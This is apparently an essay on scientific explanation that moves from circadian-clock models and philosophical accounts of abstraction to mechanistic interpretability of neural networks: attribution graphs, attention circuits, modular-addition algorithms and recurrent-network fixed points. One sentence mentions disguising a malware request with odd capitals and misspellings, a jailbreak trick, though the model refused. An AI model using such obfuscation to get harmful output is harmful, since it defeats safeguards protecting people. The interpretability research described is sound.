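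We can't answer either of our two test questions from the motifs. Ueda deliberately left the identities of the genes out of his diagram. Bechtel himself points out that the 24-hour period depends on delays that the diagram also omits. For example, the proteins PER and CRY have to pair up before they can enter the nucleus, which takes a long time. Elowitz and Leibler's bacteria have one of the same motifs but a much shorter period.

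In Chirimuuta's own examples, the question also changes. Some models in neuroscience explain why a circuit performs a particular computation by showing that it is an efficient way to encode information. Knowing the molecules involved wouldn't help answer that question, but it would help explain how the circuit performs the computation.

### Models that show why details don't matter

In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made a stronger claim for abstraction, arguing that some very simple models, which they call minimal models, explain by showing why the details don't matter. In the standard example, from physics, every magnet of a certain kind has a critical temperature at which it loses its magnetism, and every fluid has a critical point at which its liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Magnets and fluids are made of very different things, but they behave alike near these points.

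Physicists explain the similarity with a technique called renormalisation. They repeatedly replace small blocks of a material with averages and see which of the material's properties still affect the result. Most microscopic details no longer do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the properties that still matter include the material's symmetries and the number of dimensions it extends in.

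If we want to know why magnets and fluids are alike, adding details about iron atoms would make the explanation worse, because it would then be true only of iron. This is the best reason to think that detail can be harmful, but it applies only when we ask what different systems have in common. A physicist who wants to know the critical temperature of iron still needs the details.

Bechtel describes a similar explanation for the fruit fly's clock, although it doesn't answer either of the test questions. A pulse of light shifts the time of day at which flies emerge from their pupae. In 1970 Winfree showed that the effect depends on how long the pulse lasts. A short pulse moves the rhythm slightly forwards or backwards, while a long one resets it to nearly the same point in the cycle, wherever it was before.

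Suppose we give the pulse at every possible phase, from the start of one cycle to the start of the next, and record the new phase each time. With short pulses, the new phase goes through one full cycle. With long pulses, it moves back and forth a little and returns to where it began without completing a cycle. The number of cycles must be a whole number, because the first and last pulses come at the same phase. A whole number can't change gradually from 1 to 0, so at some length in between, there must be a pulse after which the new phase either jumps or doesn't exist.

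Winfree calculated that this should happen with a 50-second pulse given 6.8 hours after the flies went into darkness. He then ran 44 more experiments close to that point. The flies' daily rhythm became faint or disappeared, and Winfree concluded that the clock had in effect stopped.

Winfree made the prediction without knowing anything about the clock's molecules, which nobody had yet identified. His argument applies to any clock that light can reset in both ways, so adding PER's rate of decay wouldn't strengthen it. But the argument doesn't explain why the critical pulse lasts 50 seconds rather than 20. He had to get the duration from his data, and explaining it would require the clock's dynamics.

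Critics of such examples object that the explanations still rest on causal facts. This seems right. Short and long pulses affect the flies differently, which is a causal fact, and we use the mathematics only to work out what follows from it. Likewise, confining a magnetic material to a very thin film, which reduces its effective dimensions from three to two, would change its behaviour near the critical temperature. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks we reach all good explanations by starting with the causal facts and removing whatever made no difference. To explain why a window broke, for example, we can leave out facts that affected only the shapes of the pieces. On his view, whatever remains is still a causal explanation. Batterman, however, thinks renormalisation gives a non-causal explanation. Both accept that we can leave out details that make no difference to what we are explaining.

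### When a variable makes no further difference

James Woodward holds that a causal explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if the causes had been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that low-level explanations would then always be better, because they always cover more of these alternatives.

In a 2021 paper, Woodward replies with the idea of conditional irrelevance. We may leave out a lower-level variable if it makes no further difference to the outcome given the values of the higher-level variables.

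Suppose a lift sounds an alarm when the people and luggage in it weigh more than 600 kilograms in total. The individual weights matter because they determine the total. But if Ana hands Ben a 10-kilogram suitcase, the load each of them puts on the floor changes, while the total stays the same and the alarm is unaffected. Once we know the total, we learn nothing more about the alarm from the individual weights.

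Let L be the low-level variables, H the high-level variables that L determines, and E the outcome. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given H, if changing L without changing H never changes E. The earlier condition for a coarse rule is a special case in which H is the system's current group and E is its next one.

A variable can be irrelevant to one outcome and relevant to another. To tell whether the floor of the lift tilts, we need to know where the heavy passengers stand, not just the total weight.

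The clock's two test questions likewise depend on different facts. If a different gene and protein had exactly the same rates and effects as *per* and PER, the period would be the same. So once we know the rates and how the molecules affect one another, the identity of the gene makes no further difference to the period. The chemical details of how PER breaks down also make no further difference once we know how fast it breaks down at each concentration. The answer to the other question depends on which gene the loop contains, and once we know that, the rates make no further difference.

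We are not justified in leaving out the rates when we explain the period by the stages. The period still depends on the rates when the stages stay the same, as we saw when we multiplied all the rates by four.

This answers the objection about low-level explanations fairly well. A description of every molecule would let us work out many more things about the fly, but we would not find that the period depends on anything beyond the rates and the connections. Finding out whether a variable is conditionally irrelevant is hard, because we may have to vary it while holding the higher-level variables fixed. In a living cell, this can be harder than measuring the variable.

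### Whether the reader has to understand it

Ratti and López Rubio give a different reason for leaving things out. They argue that a model explains less as it gains components, because biologists can turn a model into an explanation only if they can understand it. They point out that models built by machine learning perform better with more components, and conclude that such models become less explanatory as they improve.

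One could reply that how easy a model is to understand depends on the reader. Whether the breakdown of PER affects the circadian clock's period doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the equations. If a model with 100 equations confuses a student but makes sense to a specialist, the difference comes from their training, since the model is the same.

This reply is right about what makes a factor relevant, but it doesn't settle whether a model is a good explanation. People also give explanations to help one another understand, and a correct explanation that nobody can follow doesn't do that. So the researchers who felt they couldn't learn from their simulations why the mammalian clock oscillates had a reasonable complaint. Ueda's diagram gave them an explanation they could follow, even though every connection in it was already in the larger models.

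It seems best to judge relevance and intelligibility separately. If a model is too large to follow, we can explain it in parts, draw a diagram or start with a simplified version, without denying that the omitted parts matter. Intelligibility is also a poor guide to whether we can leave out the dynamics. The five stages of the fly's clock are much easier to follow than Goodwin's three equations, but someone who wants to know why the period is 24 hours needs the rates.

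### A rule for leaving out the dynamics

The arguments about relevance support a simple rule:

We may leave the dynamics out of an explanation if the question has the same answer under every dynamics compatible with the stages.

By this rule, we may leave out the rates when someone asks which gene is involved, but not when they ask why the period is about 24 hours. Rates that can vary without changing the answer don't make a difference to the contrast we are asking about. In Woodward's terms, they are conditionally irrelevant given the stages.

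The rule needs to cover only the dynamics that remain possible given the rest of the explanation and what the speaker and listener already take for granted. If both know that flies live for weeks, they can ignore the possibility that copying *per* takes a century. Without this limit, someone might object that almost no question passes, because we can always imagine very strange dynamics.

This also means that an explanation can include only some of the dynamics, and how much it needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. In the version of Goodwin's loop with equal decay rates, the period at the threshold is about 3.6/b. If we know only that b is between 0.14 and 0.16 per hour, the period is between about 22.7 and 25.9 hours. This range is enough to explain why the period is about 24 hours rather than 6, but not why one mutant's rhythm is an hour shorter than another's.

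An explanation can leave out the dynamics, but researchers still have to check that the answer doesn't depend on them. Sometimes this is obvious, as with the gene. In other cases, such as the magnets and fluids, it took a good deal of mathematics to show. If nobody has checked, a list of stages may happen to give the right answer, but we have no good reason to rely on it.

The rule is easiest to misapply when two questions sound alike, such as which genes the clock contains and which genes it needs. The answer to the first doesn't depend on the rates, but the answer to the second may. The mammalian clock contains two similar genes, *Cry1* and *Cry2*, and Bechtel reports that removing only one has little effect, because the other compensates by oscillating more strongly. A list of stages that mentions *Cry1* would be correct, but it would be wrong to infer from it that the clock stops without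 *Cry1*.

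## What circuit accounts of neural networks describe

A neural network's forward pass runs in stages, because the program finishes each layer before it starts the next. The activations after one layer are the state variables and the next layer's weights supply the transition rule, so the program and its weights together are a thick description of the forward pass.

A layer-by-layer account is thick only if it describes how each stage computes the next, so that we could work out what the network would do with a different input. Suppose researchers find that a model's activations represent a city after layer 5, the state that contains it after layer 10 and the state's capital after layer 15. These stages are real and in the right order, but the same list could be true of a network that stores the capital for each city separately and works out the state as a by-product.

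The weights do specify this, but nobody can follow billions of them. Researchers who study circuits are in effect looking for a few variables that summarise the activations and, at least approximately, follow a coarse rule of their own. For any circuit account, we can ask what its variables are, whether it gives a rule, and for which inputs the rule holds.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for tracing how a language model arrives at a particular answer. A transformer's layers usually contain a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) as well as attention heads. The MLP processes the information at each position separately, and its neurons are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things.

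Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It consists of features, each of which reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training reduces the difference between the real and imitated outputs, and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

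A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for the original model's MLPs and keeps its attention heads. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

A replacement model that gives a different answer is no use for explaining the original one. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the transcoder's error there. They also freeze the attention patterns, which record how much each position attends to each of the others, and the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original output exactly, however poor the transcoder is.

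With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If a source feature has activation a and its connection to a target has strength w, it contributes aw, and the target's total input is

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

The target becomes active if h is above its threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 4, and receives 3 from features for Texas and 2 from features for naming a capital. This feature is active with both inputs but not with either one alone.

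An attribution graph shows the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs as nodes, and the contributions between them as edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

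### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and the two paths combine to promote "Austin". The model uses a shortcut alongside these two steps.

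Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

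This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about Texas. But the simplified diagram, with arrows from Dallas to Texas to Austin, is a thin description because it doesn't show how strongly one group of features must activate another to change the answer. The full graph includes those strengths, but only for one prompt. It resembles the thermostat description that gave a time for each stage in a 10-degree room and was wrong about every other room.

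Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the local model predicts the effects of interventions. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the local model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the predicted sizes could be very wrong even when the directions were roughly right. So the graph's rule works fairly well for a single step, but we can't rely on it to predict a disturbance's effects across many layers.

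A circuit account can correctly predict which part of a model's answer will change when features are suppressed, but not always what it will change to. To add 36 and 59, the model studied by Ameisen and colleagues estimates the size of the answer along one path and works out the last digit along another, and the two together give 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

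A transition rule can also explain why a stage exists at all. The graph for 36 + 59 contains features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. To see why the model can't detect the sum directly, suppose a feature's input h(x, y) is a contribution from x plus a contribution from y, and the feature is active when h is above zero. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

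A feature that detected a sum of 5 would be active for both pairs on the left. The right side would then also be positive, so the feature would have to be active for at least one pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step before it can detect a sum.

Some stages in a graph may come from the method. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does reinforce "Copenhagen" gradually, the graph leaves that process out.

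Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are successful cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the fixed attention patterns hide

A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information each head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" in the text. The model's choice of that word over another depends on the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. The researchers found many prompts for which this problem makes the graphs "essentially useless".

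Error terms can also hide an explanation. Someone used odd capitals and misspellings to disguise a request to write malware, and the model refused it. Almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace which words led to the refusal.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention a few months later. A head scores each pair of positions by the formula

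score = qᵀWk

where q holds the activations at the current position, k holds those at the position it might attend to, and W comes from the head's weights. If we write q and k as sums of features, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, and we can see which pairs raised or lowered it. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads seem to look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", the model stopped repeating it and predicted other names typical of aunts.

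Their most interesting case is a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence that the model works out that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question, as they had expected. Whether the question mentioned yellow or red, the next step received broadly similar features from the word "banana", so those features didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference was in the attention heads, one set of which attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Changing the colour feature in these heads' input from yellow to red was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

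The extended method still leaves parts out. An attention head converts its scores into proportions that add up to 1, so explaining why it attended to one position may require knowing why the others scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also had to give up transcoders, so the effects of features through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt they studied.

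Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that leaves most attention connections with no effect. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90 percent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting account is simpler, but it describes a different model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses the original method of fixing the attention patterns, and acknowledges that its graphs leave out the effects of features on attention.

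### An earlier circuit for names

The best-known earlier circuit has roughly the opposite gap, because it consists of attention heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

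They found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to be involved, and sorted them into seven classes by what they do. In simplified form, the process has three stages:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others pass this on in a way that reduces later attention to "John".
3. The last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remained 87 percent as strong as before. They also tested whether each head in the circuit was necessary, and whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model had similar effects. The circuit failed this last test for some sets of heads found by a targeted search, so it was incomplete. Some heads also take over when others fail,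 which complicates any test by removal.

This account is thicker than the three stages suggest, because Wang and colleagues also traced how the middle group changes the attention of the last group. But it still mostly describes which heads attend where and what they copy. We can't use it to calculate how strongly the model will prefer "Mary" in a new sentence.

A circuit's apparent size also depends on the parts we use to describe it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 transcoder features explain most of the model's subject-verb agreement behaviour, whereas it takes about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

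### Addition on a circle

We have to turn to much smaller networks for an account that includes a formula. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, which is 113 in the best-known case. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, and dividing by 113 leaves a remainder of 17.

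They found that the network treats addition as rotation around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. The network has a handful of frequencies w, each equal to 2πk/113 for some whole number k. For each frequency:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
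3. The output weights combine the results with cos(wc) and sin(wc) to score every possible answer c.

The score for c at each frequency is proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is zero or k turns and the score is 1. For any other c, the angle isn't a whole number of turns, because 113 is prime and divides neither k nor the difference between c and the right answer.

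One frequency would be enough to make the right answer win, but only just. Suppose the network is adding 50 and 80 and has the frequencies given by k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, all with equal weight:

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 14 only | Total score with all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 16 or 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

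With k = 14 alone, the answers 9 and 25 score within 0.002 of the right one, because an error of 8 rotates the angle by almost exactly a full circle. Each frequency has its own near misses, but only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. When the scores from all five frequencies are added, the next-highest answers, 1 and 33, score 2.41 less than the right one.

This is a much thicker description than the others, since we can use it to derive the network's answer to any sum. It also explains why the network uses several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it completely understandable. But the second step contains a gap. By the usual formula,

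cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

so the network has to multiply facts about a by facts about b. Its MLP neurons only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons get from one to the other.

### How neurons can double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues filled this gap for a closely related kind of network in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Their network adds modulo 59, so w is now 2πk/59. Its attention is constant, so the MLP always receives an average of the two numbers' positions on the circle. This average lies at the angle halfway between them, s = w(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double that angle to find the sum. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had named this method the "pizza" algorithm in 2023, but they had confirmed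 the doubling only by running every possible input.

Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the weights. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, a fixed shift in its angle. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and it contributes to the score of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase in the output is almost exactly twice the phase in the input, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over many such neurons is therefore close to an integral:

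∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ goes once around the circle.

We can check this by writing u for s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), which equals

cos(2u) cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin(2u) sin(w(a + b − c))

The sine part cancels because its contributions at u and −u are equal and opposite. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) multiplied by the integral of cos(u) cos(2u) from −π/2 to π/2, the range in which ReLU lets the signal through. This integral is 2/3.

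The neurons together estimate the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle, whose position depends on the neuron's phase and whose width depends on its weights. In the main network studied, which had 512 neurons, the estimate was within 3 to 5 percent of the exact integral on average. The account also explains why the phases are spread out. If they were close together, the rectangles would cover only part of the curve and the estimate would be poor.

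In the pizza algorithm, each frequency's score has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, because the average of two points on opposite sides of a circle lies near the centre. When k = 12 and a and b differ by 27, this factor is only 0.027, so that frequency hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. But the network's scores fitted the formula without the factor better (R² = 0.98) than the formula with it (0.86). By studying the leftover error, Yip and colleagues traced this mismatch to a weaker signal in the same neurons at twice the main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score just when the main signal fails.

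They repeated the analysis on another 150 networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in those 100 the integral was a good approximation for 82 percent of the frequencies. This solution is common but not the only one. Because these networks have constant attention, the result doesn't show how the MLP works in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed.

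Choosing the right variables can make a network's algorithm easier to interpret, as it does for multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and to multiply two powers we add their exponents. A network trained to multiply modulo 113 does this addition, and it uses only a few frequencies when we arrange the numbers by exponent. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier researchers had been looking at the wrong quantities. They arranged the numbers by size and found that networks trained to multiply seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm.

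### Proofs as a measure of explanation

In *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues suggested measuring how much we understand about a network by proving something about its performance, such as a minimum accuracy, and seeing how long the proof is and how tight the bound is. Running every input gives an exact answer, but it requires a long proof and no understanding. If we know how the network works, we can skip most of the cases, and if our account is accurate, the bound will still be close to the truth. They tried this on small transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding.

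Yip and colleagues applied the measure to the MLP in their network. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and the MLP has 512 neurons connected to 128 activations. A brute-force check takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, or 228 million. They aimed for a method whose number of operations grows with the number of weights plus the number of sums, about 69,000 before constant factors.

With the integral, Yip and colleagues could bound the MLP's error for every sum without running the MLP on any of them. The bounds ranged from 48 to 70 percent of the size of the exact result, while the true errors were 3 to 5 percent. The bounds are loose, but any bound below 100 percent shows that the account constrains what the MLP does. They attribute most of the gap to not knowing how to calculate efficiently where the rectangles overlap and how their errors cancel.

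This measure separates thick descriptions from thin ones quite well. We can't derive any limit on the error from the statement "the MLP doubles the angle". A complete table of inputs and outputs gives a limit, but we have to check every entry. Proof length also gives us a reason to prefer the integral to the table, even though both let us derive the output.

However, the measure depends on what we choose to prove, and a short proof about accuracy may leave out the part of the mechanism we care about. It is also hard to apply to larger models. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check by brute force for comparison. Gross and colleagues also found that small errors with no apparent pattern add up and weaken the bounds, a problem that is likely to be worse in a model with many layers.

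### What philosophers have asked of such accounts

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how the trained system works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover how an organism's parts work together. Marcin Rabiza makes a similar case in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, and divides the work into decomposing a system, localising each function in a part and recomposing the whole.

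Recomposition distinguishes a thick account from a list of parts. Researchers can decompose a model into features and show that each one matters, yet still not know whether the features together would produce the behaviour. Running the replacement model without error terms tests this directly, and in the 18-layer model it reproduced the original's output half the time. The sum of cosines passes a much stricter test, but on a far simpler task.

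Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a more formal standard. Roughly speaking, they define the field as the search for explanations that are about the network itself (model-level), refer to things that are really in it (ontic), trace a continuous causal chain from input to output (causal-mechanistic), and could turn out to be false (falsifiable). They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the activations it predicts to match the network's at every layer.

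By this standard, the 87 percent for Wang and colleagues' circuit measures behavioural faithfulness. A local replacement model matches every activation on its prompt, but only because Ameisen and colleagues chose the error terms to make it match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by requiring a match over a distribution of inputs, which error terms calculated for one prompt can't provide.

The causal chain is harder to judge. In Nanda and colleagues' account, each step leads to the next, but nobody had described how the MLP step works. The attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" likewise doesn't describe how the heads select what to attend to. A chain can also be continuous without being thick, as with the thermostat's coil and bending strip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to requiring a rule when they say that explanations should be "runnable", like a sketch of a program.

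The demand that an explanation match every layer seems too strict for some purposes. If a model reinforces "Copenhagen" over seven layers, and we only want to know which country it will name, an account that treats those layers as one step is enough if it gives the right result. We would need an account of each layer to explain what happens when someone disturbs the fourth.

### Where the methods stood in late 2026

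Researchers had improved the transcoders somewhat by late 2026, more on some measures than on others. Ameisen and colleagues had introduced a replacement score, which is the share of influence from the input to the output that never passes through an error term. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder divide a fixed number of active features among the layers as each token requires. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 over a version that fixes the number for each layer. The completeness score, which is more lenient, rose by 0.008.

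These are modest gains, and a higher score doesn't guarantee a better rule. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely the imitated outputs match the MLPs' real ones, from replacement, which is whether the substituted model as a whole makes the same predictions as the original. Despite its name, the replacement score measures reconstruction. In the paper's tests, transcoders were competitive at reconstruction, but the predictions of models using them differed substantially more from the original model's than those of versions built from the model's own neurons. Replacement is the more relevant test for a thick description, since small errors in each layer's output can still lead to a different answer.

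Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that its standards are still evolving. The open problems they list include incomplete explanations, methods that don't scale, and whether the proxies that researchers study are faithful to the original model. They also distinguish an ambitious programme, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by whether they help with a particular task. The account of Dallas and Texas might satisfy someone with a pragmatic aim, since it was enough for researchers to change the model's answer to "Sacramento", but it is a sketch by the standards of the ambitious programme.

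## Where change over time matters in neural networks

The circuit accounts of Dallas, of names and of addition each describe one forward pass, which ends in a single prediction. But some networks apply the same layers to their own output many times, a chatbot reads back every token it produces, and training changes the weights over weeks or months. Even within one forward pass, we can treat the layers as moments in time. A thick account needs different state variables and a different rule in each case:

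| Kind of change | State variables | Transition rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrence | activations carried from one step to the next | the same update at every step, applied to the next input |
| Depth | activations at every position after a layer | the next layer's update, with its own weights |
| Generation | the text so far | a forward pass, then the selection of a token |
| Training | the weights, and any running averages the training program keeps | the adjustment after each batch of data |

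The company that trains a network already has all four rules, because they are computer code. As with the forward pass, researchers are looking for a version of the rules small enough to reason with.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks were the usual choice for text before transformers. They keep a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and update it from each new input x:

h_next = F(h, x)

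A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. The seedling cabinet has one when its heater is off, at the temperature of the room. Near a fixed point, a small departure d follows approximately

d_next = Jd

where J is a table, called the Jacobian, of how strongly each number in the next state responds to each number in the present one. In certain directions, J just multiplies the departure by a number λ. If every λ is smaller than 1 in size, all small departures die away and the fixed point is an attractor. If departures shrink in some directions and grow in others, it is a saddle. A saddle resembles a mountain pass, where a small push decides which valley a ball rolls into.

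Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, used fixed points to work out how trained recurrent networks perform their tasks. Their networks change continuously, so a fixed point is a state x where the rate of change F(x) is zero. If we simply run such a network, it may settle on an attractor, but it will almost never stop at a saddle. They therefore defined

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero only at a fixed point, whatever its kind. Starting from many states that the network visits during its task, a computer adjusts x to make q as small as possible. The search also finds slow points, where the state changes so little that the same analysis still works.

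One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. A pulse of +1 or −1 on an input had to set the matching output to that value until the next pulse on that input, so the network had to be able to hold any of eight combinations of outputs. They searched from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed to a different memory.

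This map of attractors and saddles explains why a weak pulse has no lasting effect while a strong one changes the memory. The method also worked for a 200-unit network that produced rhythms at 51 frequencies. Each rhythm circled an unstable fixed point, and the linear equations near that point predicted its frequency almost correctly, even though the network's state stayed far from the point.

### A line that adds up words

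*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. Each network had about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a line. "Amazing" moves the network's state towards one end of the line and "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. This is called a line attractor because the state returns to the line after a disturbance but stays wherever it lands along it.

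If p is the position along the line and w is the push from the current word, the rule is roughly

p_next = λp + w

with λ very close to 1. In one network, the effect of a word along this direction faded over about 1,000 words, which means that λ is about 0.999. The average review had about 175 words, so the first word still has about 84 percent of its effect at the end. In the next-slowest directions, which fade over about 100 words, only about 17 percent would remain. The network therefore works mostly by adding up positive and negative words, and one short equation stands in for a large set of equations that nobody could follow.

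The short equation is only an approximation. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the network's update with linear rules fitted near the fixed points, the error was about 10 percent after one step. The errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the network. The equation also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network might handle "not bad". A simple classifier that ignores word order got 93.4 percent of the Yelp reviews right, and the network got 95.1 percent. The line may account for most of the network's accuracy, but not for its advantage over the simple classifier. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied context with the same kind of search.

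Researchers still use the approach from these older studies. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into more than two categories have a similar structure, with a triangle of attractors for three categories instead of a line. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, much as lobster circuits produce one rhythm with many different synaptic strengths. This suggests that it is better to look for the arrangement than for the individual weights.

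Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, studied a more complicated case, a network of 4,096 neurons that processes an image and then updates its state for 50 steps before answering. The network also keeps a memory of which neurons have been active together. With the memory held constant, the state settled on a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 tests. Normally, though, the memory changes at every step and moves the fixed point, so the state trails one step behind. On average, it is 5.9 away from the previous fixed point and 41.4 away from the current one.

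If we hold the memory constant, we can see where the state is heading, but not why its target moves. To explain that, we also need the rule for how the memory changes, since the memory is itself a state variable. Hannagan, for example, tested whether the hidden chain of patterns that activity passes along within a single step could explain the waves of activity that cross the network. If it could, we might expect neurons early in the chain to peak first, but the correlation between a neuron's place in the chain and the time of its peak was only −0.08. The chain changes at every step, so no single ordering applies to all 50 steps.

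### Layers as moments in time

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the activations it receives:

h_next = h + f(h)

Suppose h instead changed smoothly at the rate dh/dt = f(h). The simplest way to approximate this change on a computer is Euler's method, which treats the rate as constant for a short time Δ and adds Δ × f(h) to h. A layer has the same form as one of these steps with Δ = 1, which is why researchers sometimes describe a transformer as a dynamical system, with depth treated as time.

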